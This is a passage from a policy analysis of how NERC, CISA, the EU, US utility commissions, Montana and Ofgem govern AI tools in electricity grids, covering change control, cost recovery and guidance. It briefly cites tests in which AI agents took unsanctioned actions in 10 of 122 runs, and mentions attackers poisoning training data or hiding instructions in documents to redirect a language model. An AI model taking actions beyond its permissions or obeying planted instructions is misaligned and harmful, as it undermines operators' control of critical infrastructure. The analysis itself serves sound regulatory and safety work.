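None of these steps requires anyone to check the adviser's recommendations. Version 4.3 would pass even if it started recommending the wrong switches, as long as its ports stayed closed and its logs kept running. A sensible utility would also test the recommendations, and could conveniently do so during the trial on a test system, but an auditor could not cite the utility under CIP-010 for skipping that test.

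### When a vendor updates only the model

Keirsten Brager argues in *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post from Ampyx Cyber, that a vendor's model update can change a tool's behaviour without changing the CIP-010 baseline. The update might then never go through the utility's change process. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on security, has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. The standard's wording mostly supports the argument, but whether it holds depends on how the update is delivered.

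An update that comes as a new version of the vendor's program changes the baseline, as in the example above, so the argument fails. But many machine learning products keep the model, a large file of numerical parameters, separate from the program that loads it and does the arithmetic. A vendor can replace the file and leave the program at version 4.2. The baseline lists software, ports and patches, and NERC's glossary distinguishes the software in a device from the data in it. A file of parameters looks more like data. An auditor could argue that it is software because it determines what the program does, but the utility would have the stronger case under the current text.

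The argument that the standard covers a model is even weaker when the utility trains the model itself. CIP-010-4 requires a utility's baseline to record the version of commercial and open-source software, but only the presence of custom software. A utility that retrained an in-house model every morning, as ERCOT does with its forecasters, could therefore keep the same baseline entry all year. The duty to check a file's source and integrity also does not apply to custom software.

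If the model runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can replace it without changing anything on the utility's equipment. A hosted day-ahead forecaster is outside the CIP standards. A hosted tool whose advice could harm the grid within 15 minutes would be a larger problem, because the utility would have to show that the vendor's servers met the standards.

Brager gives two other examples of changes that might bypass the process. A vendor could switch on a new feature in a product approved two years earlier, which may not change the version number if the feature was already in the code. An employee could also connect an approved tool to a new data source, which changes the baseline only if the connection opens a port or needs new software. Either change could let the tool do something that nobody considered when the utility approved it.

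Brager treats AI agents' access as a question under CIP-004, the personnel standard, which requires background checks and training for people with access to important systems. An agent working under an operator's login has the operator's access, but nobody can run a background check on it. Brager cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Those tests were cybersecurity exercises that did not involve a utility, so the rate is weak evidence of how a grid assistant with narrow permissions would behave, but it is a good reason to keep the permissions narrow.

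### The revisions for virtual machines

A virtual machine is a software copy of a computer. One physical server can run dozens of them, and staff can create, move or delete one in minutes, which makes a fixed record of each machine hard to maintain. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 revised CIP standards meant to accommodate virtual machines, including CIP-010-5, which drops the baseline.

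The revisions are not yet in force. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) gives 1 July 2028 as the effective date, and *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), from Ontario's system operator, IESO, gives the same date for the province. Under NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024), a company can switch earlier, on one of three dates. The first falls on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 every company still has to follow CIP-010-4.

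In the new version, a company must authorise a change if it alters the behaviour of one or more cybersecurity controls, other than physical and procedural ones. These controls are firewalls, logins, logs and similar protections. The requirement does not solve the vendor-update problem, because an update can make a model recommend different switches without changing how any of these protections behave.

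| Change at a high-impact control centre | CIP-010-4 (now) | CIP-010-5 (from July 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the adviser program | Needs authorisation | Needs it if a security control behaves differently |
| New model file, same program version | Probably exempt | Exempt unless a security control behaves differently |
| Daily retraining on the utility's server | Probably exempt | Exempt unless a security control behaves differently |
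| New model on the vendor's servers | Exempt | Exempt |
| New model file for an intrusion detector | Probably exempt | Probably needs authorisation |

For most grid tools, the new version of the rule is, if anything, narrower. NERC lists software updates among its examples of changes that may alter a security control, so a cautious company would probably still put an update such as version 4.3 through its change process. But it could decide that a particular update did not affect security and needed no authorisation.

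The last row shows the opposite case. If a utility relies on a machine learning model to detect malware or suspicious events, a new model file can alter which attacks are caught, which changes a security control. A utility may therefore have to authorise and check updates to a model used for network security, but not updates to one used for advice to operators. The EU AI Act tends to be less strict about security models, since it does not treat parts used solely for cybersecurity as safety components.

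CIP-010-5 will extend the duty to verify source and integrity to all software installations, including the custom programs that the present rule leaves out, but only where the source offers a method for doing so. It also accepts records that authorise a system to make changes automatically. A utility could use such a record to approve an automatic retraining process once, instead of approving each day's model.

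A utility might want to run its forecaster and its main control software as separate virtual machines on one server. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains that the software dividing up the server must then keep them isolated, and changes to those isolation controls come under CIP-010. Alternatively, the utility can treat every virtual machine on the server as if it had the highest rating of any of them. This is simpler but brings an otherwise exempt forecaster under the full set of rules.

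FERC was less comfortable with a new exception in the revised standards. The exception, worded "per system capability", lets a company use an equally effective alternative when a system cannot perform a required security action. NERC gave the example of a sealed "black box" device with few settings, which could also describe a relay with a built-in neural network. Companies now need approval for comparable exceptions, but under NERC's proposal they would have decided for themselves without reporting it. FERC approved the wording but ordered NERC to write clear criteria, collect reports from companies and publish combined figures in an annual report to FERC. The exception concerns security functions such as logging, so a company does not need it to justify a model that nobody can interpret.

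Another standard, CIP-015-1, will introduce a different kind of baseline, which describes normal traffic inside the protected network. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) warns utilities not to confuse it with the one in CIP-010. Monitoring traffic against this baseline might show that an updated tool had begun contacting an unfamiliar server, but it would not detect a change in the tool's advice if the traffic looked the same.

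### Suppliers and cloud services

The supplier standard, CIP-013, is the obvious place to look for rules on vendor updates that the change rules do not cover. It requires companies to have a plan for managing security risks when they buy high- and medium-impact systems. The plan must cover, among other things, how vendors will report security incidents and known vulnerabilities, how the company will check the integrity of software, and how the company and vendor will control remote access. The required topics do not include notice that a model has been retrained or has become less accurate.

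A utility can ask for that notice in its contract, but CIP-013 does not require the vendor to agree. NERC's supplier rules do not cover the actual contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A large utility can probably insist on notice, but a small one buying a standard product may have to accept the vendor's terms or go without the product.

In a final rule on supply chains, FERC told NERC to extend the supplier rules to certain network-connected equipment and to propose the changes within 18 months of the rule's effective date. The extension could cover forecasting software that sits on a control centre's protected network but does not meet the 15-minute test.

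The CIP standards do not ban cloud services by name, but a company with a high-impact system has to show which devices run it, who can physically reach them and what patches they have. A cloud provider moves work among thousands of shared machines and may be unable or unwilling to provide this evidence for one customer. In practice, this keeps real-time advisers and controllers on the utility's own computers, while day-ahead forecasters can run in the cloud.

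The virtual machine revisions do not settle this. GE Vernova, a maker of grid equipment, asked FERC to address cloud deployment in its order, but FERC declined because the subject was outside the proceeding. *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, adds that cloud services may increase a company's supplier duties.

The standards protect information that would help someone attack a covered system, such as a network diagram with device addresses, even when the tool handling it is not restricted. A utility may store this information in the cloud if it controls who can use it. An engineer who pastes such a diagram into a public chatbot could therefore cause a violation, even though the chatbot has no connection to the grid.

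### Government guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The partners included the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Britain, Canada and Germany. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes. The advice is voluntary and covers all critical infrastructure. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

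Unlike the CIP standards, the guidance treats a wrong answer as a risk even when nobody has attacked the system. It warns about drift and recommends setting thresholds at which a company switches back to a method without AI. For example, a utility could return to its old demand forecast whenever the new one missed by more than 5% for three hours. The guidance also recommends that operators be able to turn AI features off and that logs record an AI system's actions under its own identity, which would help investigators work out whether a person or an AI agent opened a switch.

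The advice on vendors is also closer to what a buyer of an adaptive model needs. Contracts should detail AI features and where the models are hosted, and vendors should report any signs they find that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This would not cover every update, but it is more than CIP-013 requires.

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It does not object to machine learning near equipment as such, and describes small, pre-trained models that already run on some local controllers. It says language models are typically found on business networks, perhaps working with data exported from the control side.

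Under the guidance, owners should also compare false alarms with the number of real events, which is easy to overlook when a vendor advertises high accuracy. If a warning tool checks 10,000 readings a day, wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones and catches the single real fault, operators get about 101 alarms for one fault and may soon stop checking them closely.

AI systems also give attackers new targets. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, feed misleading inputs to a model in service, or hide instructions in a document to redirect a language model that reads it. CISA recommends controlling access to data, testing models in simulation before deployment, and sending data out of the control network without leaving a permanent path back in.

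The 15-minute test leaves a gap. The computer that trains a voltage controller may be on an office network, and the CIP standards would probably not cover it because switching it off would not affect the grid within 15 minutes. But the controller itself could be a high-impact system, and an attacker who corrupted its training data could affect the grid a week later without breaking into any protected computer.

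CISA's guidance recommends regularly updating models with fresh data and validating them before deployment. Staff can do both for a model that changes once a quarter, but validation would have to be largely automatic for one that retrains every morning, and the guidance does not specify how good the automatic check should be. It also says that current AI standards are mostly designed for office IT, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining models are adequate for operational technology.

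### Europe's network code on cybersecurity

The EU has a binding cybersecurity code for electricity, Commission Regulation 2024/1366. It starts from processes, such as balancing a grid, whereas NERC starts from devices. ENTSO-E's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025), a proposal for how to apply the code, describes three steps for classifying these processes. ENTSO-E and the EU's association of distribution operators first list the processes that matter to the grid. They then estimate what would happen if a cyber-attack exposed, altered or blocked the information each process uses. A process is "high-impact" if the consequences exceed one threshold and "critical-impact" if they exceed a higher one.

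National authorities then classify organisations by an index of how much each could affect those processes. *Network Code on Cybersecurity (NCCS)*, a 2025 presentation on putting the code into practice, lists network operators, power producers, companies that run car chargers, and critical suppliers of information technology among the organisations in scope. A firm that sells forecasts to several system operators could therefore have duties of its own, which it ordinarily would not have under NERC's standards.

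When ENTSO-E studies the loss of information, it must consider periods long enough for all the relevant consequences to appear, with no 15-minute cut-off. Day-ahead forecasting software might therefore belong to a high-impact process in Europe, if an attacker could use it to leave a country short of power the next evening, but be exempt in North America.

High-impact organisations must assess their risks, draw up a plan to reduce them and apply a set of minimum controls. Critical-impact organisations must also apply advanced controls to their most important processes, and the national authority may inspect these organisations. The minimum supplier controls include secure software development, controlled supplier access and a right to audit a supplier's cybersecurity. The advanced supplier controls add checks that a product meets its security specifications. A right to audit could help a utility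 find out how a vendor protects its training data, but it does not entitle the utility to approve each new model.

Most of this is still being phased in. Authorities had to notify provisional high- and critical-impact organisations by 13 March 2025, and those organisations can follow the rules voluntarily until about mid-2027. According to the presentation, the first EU-wide risk assessment starts on 16 July 2026 and will shape the final controls.

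The code deals only with malicious acts. ENTSO-E's method excludes incidents with no malicious intent, so a vendor's careless update falls outside its risk assessment even if it does as much damage as an attack. Suppose a forecasting model in one of the largest countries underestimates demand by 2 GW. The operator has no cyber-attack to report if the cause was a bad retraining run. If someone tampered with the data, the attack's potential impact is classed as high, a category that covers 1.5 to 3 GW in those countries. The operator may then have to report the attack, depending on how far the attackers got, within four hours of confirming the classification.

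At first the operator may not know which of these happened. Under the presentation's rule, the operator should treat an uncertain cause as malicious and repeat the classification whenever the facts change. An operator that kept copies of yesterday's model and data could compare them with today's and perhaps identify the cause within the hour. Without copies, it might have to report an attack that turns out to be a software fault.

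The method also requires ENTSO-E to analyse the risk of relying on a single technology supplier. This could matter for machine learning because a popular forecasting service may supply many operators. If ten neighbouring operators bought forecasts from the same vendor and each was short by 300 MW on the same evening, the combined shortfall would be 3 GW, although no single operator's error would look unusual.

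## Utility commissions, Ofgem and the cost of AI tools

Price regulators influence a utility's use of AI through what they let it charge customers, while reliability and cybersecurity rules apply whatever the utility pays for its software. A US utility commission rarely approves an algorithm, but it decides whether customers pay for one and may later decide who pays for the algorithm's mistakes. Ofgem also controls what Britain's network companies may charge, and it has gone further than most energy regulators by publishing guidance on AI.

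### How a utility recovers the cost of software

A monopoly utility cannot choose its own prices. In a rate case, it presents its costs to the commission, consumer advocates and large customers challenge them, and the commission sets the revenue the utility may collect each year. The standard formula is

$$R = O + D + T + r \times B$$

where $O$ is operating cost, such as wages and fees, $D$ is depreciation (the share of past investment charged to this year) and $T$ is taxes. $B$ is the asset base, meaning investment that customers have not yet paid off, and $r$ is the allowed rate of return, which covers interest to lenders and profit to shareholders.

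A dollar of operating cost brings in a dollar of revenue. A dollar of investment brings in that dollar over several years, plus a return until customers have paid it off. A utility that buys forecasting software for $10 million and writes it off over five years at 8% therefore earns a return on it, while one that subscribes to a similar service for $2.5 million a year does not. The table shows what customers pay in each case, before taxes, in millions of dollars:

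| Year | Value at start of year | Depreciation | Return at 8% | Customers pay for purchase | Customers pay for subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.80 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 2.64 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.48 | 2.48 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.16 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| Total | | 10.0 | 2.40 | 12.40 | 12.50 |

The totals are almost the same, but the purchase includes $2.4 million of return. If the utility raises half the money from shareholders at 10% and half from lenders at 6%, shareholders get $1.5 million of that return. Customers also pay the income tax on the shareholders' part, which adds about $0.4 million at the federal rate of 21%. The purchase then costs customers $12.8 million, $0.3 million more than the subscription, but only the purchase earns shareholders a return.

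The strength of this incentive depends on the allowed return. Shareholders had to tie up their money to earn the $1.5 million, and if they could have earned 10% elsewhere at the same risk, they are no better off. The bias towards buying appears when a commission allows a higher return than investors require, and consumer advocates often argue that commissions do this.

Vendors often sell adaptive machine learning models as subscriptions, as Amperon does with its forecasts, so a utility that prefers assets it can own has a reason to choose a model it installs once. In 2016, the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (NARUC), which represents the state commissions, passed a resolution encouraging its members to consider treating cloud services and purchased software alike. New York's commission decided the same year that utilities could earn a return on some prepaid cloud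 contracts. Letting utilities earn a return on both removes the bias toward owned software, but customers may pay more for the subscription as a result.

The formula can also discourage maintenance. Suppose a utility finds, a month after its rate case, that its forecaster needs another $300,000 a year of staff time for checks and retraining. Its prices stay the same until the next case, so if that is three years away, the work would reduce profit by $900,000. The utility therefore has a financial reason to delay the work, even as the model becomes less accurate. A commission can reduce that risk by asking for a maintenance budget when the utility first requests money for the model.

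A utility may not keep the savings from an AI tool, because many states let utilities pass the cost of fuel and purchased power straight on to customers. If a better forecast cuts that cost by $5 million a year, customers save the full amount unless the commission lets the utility keep a share. The savings can be large. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) cites an independent review that found the startup Open Climate Fix had halved solar forecasting errors for Britain's system operator, saving £30 million a year in reserve costs.

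These incentives are much weaker at ERCOT, PJM and CAISO, which have no shareholders seeking a return on software. They recover their costs through fees on the companies that use the grid. FERC oversees the fees of PJM and CAISO, and the Texas utility commission oversees ERCOT's.

By contrast, Ofgem's price controls for network companies, known as RIIO, mostly set an allowance for total spending. A preset share of that spending goes into the asset base, whether the company buys equipment or pays for a service. If the share is 70%, £2.5 million spent on buying or subscribing to software adds £1.75 million to the asset base, and customers pay the other £0.75 million that year. The company also keeps part of any saving against its allowance. If it keeps half, a tool that cuts spending by £4 million earns it £2 million, so it has a reason to buy tools that work and to maintain them.

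### The prudence test

A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for money it spent imprudently. The usual test is whether a reasonable utility manager would have made the same decision with the information available at the time. A bad outcome alone does not make a decision imprudent, because the commission is not supposed to use hindsight. In many states, the commission presumes that spending was prudent until another party raises serious doubt. The utility then has to justify the spending.

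Suppose two neighbouring utilities use the same demand forecaster, it fails in an ice storm, and each has to spend an extra $40 million on emergency power. The first utility had tested the model on ten years of winter storms, compared it daily with the old forecast and set a rule for switching back. The second had turned the old forecast off after seeing a vendor's demonstration in mild weather. The first would probably recover its costs, while the second's shareholders might have to bear much of the $40 million. Because $40 million is 16 times the price of a $2.5 million subscription, the threat of a prudence review gives a utility a much stronger reason to test a model than the risk of losing the subscription fee.

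The review may take place a year or two after the storm. The utility then has to show what its staff knew that morning, which is difficult without a saved copy of that day's model. A similar problem arises if a vendor refuses to let the commission's experts examine its model. A careful utility would therefore require both saved versions and regulator access in its contract. It would also record its reasons for departing from voluntary advice, such as CISA's on fallback thresholds, in case an opponent cites that advice.

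The test can also count against a utility that avoids machine learning. If most similar companies have used a better forecasting method for years and the savings are well documented, a consumer advocate could argue that keeping the old one was imprudent. The argument would be weak while most of the published savings figures come from vendors.

Some states also ask whether an investment is "used and useful". In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), the US Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that stopped a utility from recovering about $35 million it had spent on nuclear plants it later cancelled, even though the spending had been prudent when it was made. A rule like that might spare customers the cost of a machine learning project that never reached production, but it also makes utilities reluctant to try anything that might fail. Commissions can reduce that reluctance by approving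 a small pilot in advance, with a spending cap and a requirement to report the results.

A pilot also gives a commission its best chance to obtain evidence. The commission could, for example, require the utility to publish the new model's errors every quarter next to those of the method it replaced, a comparison missing from ERCOT's published figures. Without a separate pilot, control-room software usually reaches a commission as one line in a much larger request for computer systems or grid upgrades, and the commission can approve the cost without discussing machine learning.

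### Wildfire plans

Regulators examine machine learning more closely in wildfire plans because it helps determine where utilities spend very large sums. California's big utilities use it to estimate which stretches of line are most likely to start a fire, and the estimates influence which lines they bury, insulate or clear of trees first. A state agency, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, reviews each plan and the risk models behind it. The state's utility commission decides separately what customers will pay, so an approved plan does not guarantee that the utility will recover its costs.

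Retraining a risk model can change which lines a utility buries first. Suppose a utility buries 100 miles of line at about $3 million a mile, and the next version of the model ranks those lines as low risk. A consumer advocate will ask whether the $300 million was spent on the wrong lines. The prudence test judges the decision by the information available when the utility made it, so the new ranking alone would not show that the spending was imprudent. The commission would look at whether the utility had checked the first model against actual fires and whether its engineers had raised doubts.

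The plan also affects who pays after a fire. Under Assembly Bill 1054, a 2019 California law, a utility with a valid safety certificate is presumed to have acted reasonably unless opponents raise serious doubt. The certificate requires an approved wildfire plan, so a learned risk model can indirectly help a utility recover the cost of damages from a fire it caused, although no official has certified the model itself.

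State legislatures can also change the financial incentive. AB 1054 barred California's large utilities from earning a shareholder return on $5 billion of wildfire investment, and in 2025 Senate Bill 254 did the same for another $6 billion. If a utility's $10 million of software were part of that investment, its shareholders would lose the $1.5 million in the example above, but customers would still pay for the software.

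### NARUC and state laws on AI

NARUC can advise commissioners but cannot bind them. It lists AI among its critical infrastructure topics, along with cybersecurity and emergency planning. It has published an introduction to AI for commissioners that defines the main terms and describes possible benefits. According to Daily Energy Insider's *NARUC published primer on the use of AI for utility commissioners*, the introduction concerns natural gas utilities. It would help commissioners with vocabulary, but a rate case over a control-room forecasting tool raises different questions.

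Montana has gone further with its 2025 Right to Compute Act, which covers critical infrastructure "controlled in whole or in part" by a critical AI system. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the organisation using such a system to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying it. The policy must consider the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, an international standard that the law calls "ISO/IEC 4200" (presumably a slip for 42001), or another recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

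This duty is light because the section sets no deadline and does not require the company to test the policy, file it with anyone or revise it when the model changes. A utility could start using a learned controller before it begins writing its policy. It might not need to write one if a plan it already has under NERC's cybersecurity standards counts as a federal plan, although those standards are about keeping attackers out.

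The original version of the bill, in Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), was much stricter. It would have required companies to review and test their risk policies every year and to have a fallback for keeping control of a facility without the AI system. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, legislators also removed a requirement that companies be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". For a grid, the ability to return to human control probably matters more than the policy document, which legislators kept.

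Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits "critical artificial intelligence" to systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one, and excludes systems that only do preparatory work. A system that forecasts demand a day ahead would probably be exempt as preparatory. A chatbot that gives operators recommendations is exempt if an acceptable use policy forbids it from generating unlawful content, whether or not its recommendations are safe for the grid.

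A learned voltage controller is the system most likely to be covered, but the law does not define "consequential decision." In other AI laws, such as Colorado's 2024 act, the phrase refers to decisions about people's jobs, loans or housing. A utility could argue that changing a transformer's setting does not qualify. The state could reasonably reply that the infrastructure section would then apply to almost nothing, but a court might have to decide.

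The act's main purpose is to limit government, and it may restrain Montana's utility commission as well as its utilities. It restricts state rules, conditions and tests that limit how owners use their computers, unless those restrictions serve a compelling government interest. One such interest listed in the act is making sure that AI-controlled infrastructure has a risk policy. If the commission ordered a utility to test a controller every month, the utility might argue that the order went too far. The commission could more easily defend refusing to let the utility charge customers for the controller, because the utility could still use it at its shareholders' expense.

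Congress may also limit what states can do. *AI in Energy*, from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), describes the group's campaign to defeat a federal moratorium on state AI laws and warns that Congress is still pursuing other ways to override them. A federal ban could remove duties like Montana's, but it would be less likely to affect ordinary prudence decisions, which apply to all of a utility's spending, whether or not it involves AI.

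### Ofgem's view that existing rules are enough

Ofgem consulted on draft AI guidance in December 2024 and published the final version as *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) in May 2025. A second edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026), followed a year later. In both editions, Ofgem's main conclusion was that, on its current understanding, the existing regulatory framework is appropriate to govern the use of AI. The guidance adds context and good practice, grouped under governance, risk and staff competence. It aims for AI to be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable.

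Under Ofgem's licences, a network company has the same duties whether a person or a program makes a decision, and Ofgem warns that the use of AI "does not excuse or mitigate" a breach. The company also cannot outsource its responsibility to a vendor. Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaking its licence. If the company's AI trading software fixed prices with a competitor's, competition law would allow a separate fine of up to 10% of global turnover, and a court could disqualify a director involved for up to 15 years.

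"Good practice" has much less legal force than a licence condition. A company can ignore the guidance without breaking a rule, as long as it meets its licence conditions. Following the guidance is not an automatic defence for a company that breaches its licence, because the law takes precedence in any conflict. The guidance would mostly matter where a licence condition sets a broad principle, such as treating customers fairly, and an investigator has to decide what a company should have done to meet it. Ofgem says it may take adherence to AI standards and frameworks into account when it assesses compliance. A company with a risk assessment and test records would find it easier to defend itself.

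Much of Ofgem's advice, such as considering whether AI suits the task and watching for drift, matches CISA's. Ofgem also suggests checking an AI tool against a conventional system running alongside it, and warns that staff may trust a tool too much or lose the skills to work without it. It says that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and that the reliability of the whole arrangement will depend largely on the people and equipment around the model.

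That makes Practice 5, the main addition to the second edition, harder to apply. Under it, organisations should make their use of AI transparent and explainable, in proportion to the risk. They should name people responsible for checking and interpreting results, keep records that explain the basis of AI decisions, and let users escalate a decision that looks wrong, biased or opaque. A new passage on grid management says that companies have a duty to be transparent about changes to how they buy and distribute flexible energy, and that AI's influence on those changes should be explainable.

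Suppose a system operator's software recommends buying power from a gas plant at £110 per MWh instead of from a battery at £100, because a neural network predicts that the battery will run out within 20 minutes. Under Practice 5, the operator would record that reason in enough detail for someone to check it. The battery's owner could then compare the prediction with the energy the battery held. The operator would not have to publish the network's code or training data, since Ofgem accepts that transparency does not always require this.

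The record would explain the purchase, but not why the network expected the battery to run out. Some tools estimate which inputs mattered most to a neural network's output, but their explanations are approximate and can be misleading. The prediction and its past accuracy would probably be enough explanation for a £10 price difference, but Ofgem's principle of proportionality implies a much fuller one for a controller that could disconnect a town. The guidance does not specify how full it must be, or what a company should do if no adequate explanation is possible. It leaves the company to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

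### What companies objected to

Forty-two organisations and individuals answered the first consultation, including network companies, energy suppliers, universities, Microsoft and the charity Citizens Advice. Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* (2025) reports broad support. Among the minority of critics, some wanted less prescription and others wanted more specific responsibilities for regulated companies. The critics also found the definition of AI vague and the status of the guidance unclear. Some doubted that the existing framework could deal with AI, and some pointed out that the draft did not explicitly cover third parties and unlicensed companies.

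In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025), the trade association Energy UK supported Ofgem's decision not to impose new requirements or AI reporting, but argued that the draft guidance read like a set of rules. For example, it said organisations "are expected to designate an AI officer". Energy UK wanted softer wording, such as "could be" instead of "should be". It also asked Ofgem to confirm that failing to follow the guidance would not by itself lead to enforcement, because regulators elsewhere had used guidance for compliance purposes.

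Ofgem gave way on much of the wording. The current edition only asks companies to consider the benefits of appointing someone such as an AI officer. In the draft, *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, Ofgem expected boards and senior managers to drive AI strategy, whereas the final text describes this as typical in large and medium-sized organisations. One sentence in the draft referred to "good practice expectations", which became "good practices" in the final version. A large network company may do the same things under either wording, but a company that wants to do less can now justify it more easily.

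Energy UK's point about companies without licences is harder to address by redrafting the guidance. The guidance is for everyone who uses AI in the energy sector, but Ofgem can enforce licence conditions only against licence holders. If Ofgem made the guidance binding through licences, a licensed supplier would have to pay for extra checks while an unlicensed competitor offering a similar service would not. Energy UK warned that this could put consumers at greater risk. It also raised the concern that a licensed company cannot choose which body runs the industry's technical codes, yet could suffer if that body's AI made a mistake.

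Ofgem replied that it had fully addressed the issues by revising the guidance. The document's legal status is now much clearer, but Ofgem's claim is less convincing on the definition of AI, which still covers any computer system that performs "tasks usually requiring human intelligence". Ofgem added a description of how AI differs from conventional software, but a company could still reasonably wonder whether a simple statistical demand forecast counts. This uncertainty matters little while the guidance is voluntary, but a binding rule would need a more precise definition.

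### Laboratories and sandboxes

Ofgem also helps companies try out ideas before they use them on customers or the grid. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation outcome* (2026) compares four schemes:

| Scheme | What happens | Does it involve the live system? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Reg Lab | A panel discusses a real or hypothetical use of AI with the company | No |
| AI technical sandbox | Companies test AI on representative data | No |
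| Energy Regulation Sandbox | Companies run trials with some flexibility in the rules | Yes |
| Future Regulation Sandbox (proposed) | Ofgem tests possible rule changes before adopting them | Not yet, as the rules are still in development |

Ofgem piloted the AI Reg Lab in February 2025 and made it permanent that October, with a session every four months. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises the July 2026 session, which considered how AI could support investment decisions. Participants concluded that a company should not rely on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it. They also wanted an auditable record of how the company had produced and used the output. A US utility that kept such a record would be well prepared for a prudence review. The findings are the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy.

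The technical sandbox is a 12-month pilot that Ofgem planned to start in late autumn 2026, with lessons due by the end of 2027. It should provide better evidence than discussion, because Ofgem and the company will agree in advance on the data and what counts as success. Respondents to the consultation wanted Ofgem to test whole working processes as well as models. Synthetic data would allow trials of rare events but, as with any simulation, good results will be weak evidence about conditions missing from the data.

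Neither the lab nor the technical sandbox gives regulatory approval. This keeps responsibility with the company and prevents vendors from advertising a session with Ofgem as certification. But a company can spend months in the sandbox and still not know whether Ofgem would accept its tool. Respondents asked for a clear path from testing to deployment, and Ofgem has so far promised to address this through guidance for participants.

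### Guidance or binding rules

Ofgem supports guidance, arguing that detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality, which is very difficult when technology changes this quickly. A rule written in 2023 for forecasting models might not have covered language-model agents. A fixed accuracy requirement would be hard to set, because an error of 5% may be dangerous on a small island grid but harmless on a large one. It might also lead a company to choose a model that does well on ordinary days but badly in storms. Guidance also lets a small company use a simpler process than National Grid does.

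Licence conditions already make the outcomes binding, so it would be misleading to call the British system voluntary. But as with NERC's balancing standard, a breach often becomes visible only after the harm is done. A large fine deters carelessness only if the regulator can trace that harm to the company's decisions, which may again require a saved copy of the model.

Ofgem has acknowledged part of this problem. In *AI assurance*, a request for evidence published in June 2026, it wrote that governance and risk management may not always give enough confidence in how AI systems perform in practice. Its early discussions with the industry suggested that companies lacked a shared idea of what evidence was sufficient and had limited ways to monitor AI in real time. The document proposed no new requirements. Ofgem has since consulted on *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector*, which proposes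 more good practice guidance, this time on assurance.

Frontier Economics (2026), an economics consultancy, supports clearer expectations about evidence but opposes universal error rates or a new assurance regime before the evidence justifies one. It also says that only a regulator can look for problems that affect several companies because they share a model, data source or supplier. With voluntary reporting, though, Ofgem would find such problems only if enough companies chose to send it their figures.

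Binding rules are not necessarily stronger than guidance. Montana's law is binding, yet it asks for less than Ofgem's voluntary guidance does:

| | Montana's original bill | Montana's law | Ofgem's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk policy or assessment | Required | Required, after deployment | Good practice from the outset |
| Regular review | Yearly | Not required | Good practice |
| Testing | Yearly test of the policy | Not required | Good practice for the AI system |
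| Fallback if the AI fails | Required | Not required | Good practice |

The case for binding rules is strongest for a few duties that do not depend on how a model works. A regulator could require companies to keep each version of a model that affects the grid, along with its inputs and outputs, to have a tested way to operate without it, and to report serious failures. Ofgem's objection to rules that try to cover every eventuality has little force here, because a company can save a neural network as easily as a spreadsheet. Companies would have to pay for storage and protect the data, but the cost would be small compared with that of a single failure like the $40 million one above. The case for rules about a model's design or accuracy is much weaker while regulators know so little about which requirements would help.

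Ofgem could probably apply such duties to network companies through their licences, but reaching unlicensed firms may need new legislation. The government's April 2026 review of Ofgem proposed changing what it regulates and expanding its enforcement powers. *Ofgem Review Final Report*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, notes that most of the package needs an act of Parliament. Yu's independent review, *AI deployment in electricity networks*, published in September 2026, recommends clear governance as AI systems become more autonomous. The government opened a call for evidence the same day with its *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026).

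## Which grid systems the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act attaches its main duties to a limited group of "high-risk AI systems", whereas Ofgem's guidance covers every use of AI in Britain's energy sector. A European grid company therefore first has to work out whether its tool is high-risk. Most grid tools are not, and a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand is almost certainly outside the group. A neural network that trips a generator to save an overloaded line almost certainly belongs to it. The difficult cases are controllers that adjust equipment to save money and tools that warn control-room operators.

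The software must also count as AI, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. An engineer's fixed rule that arms a remedial action scheme at 500 MW would normally not meet that definition, but a neural network that replaced the rule would.

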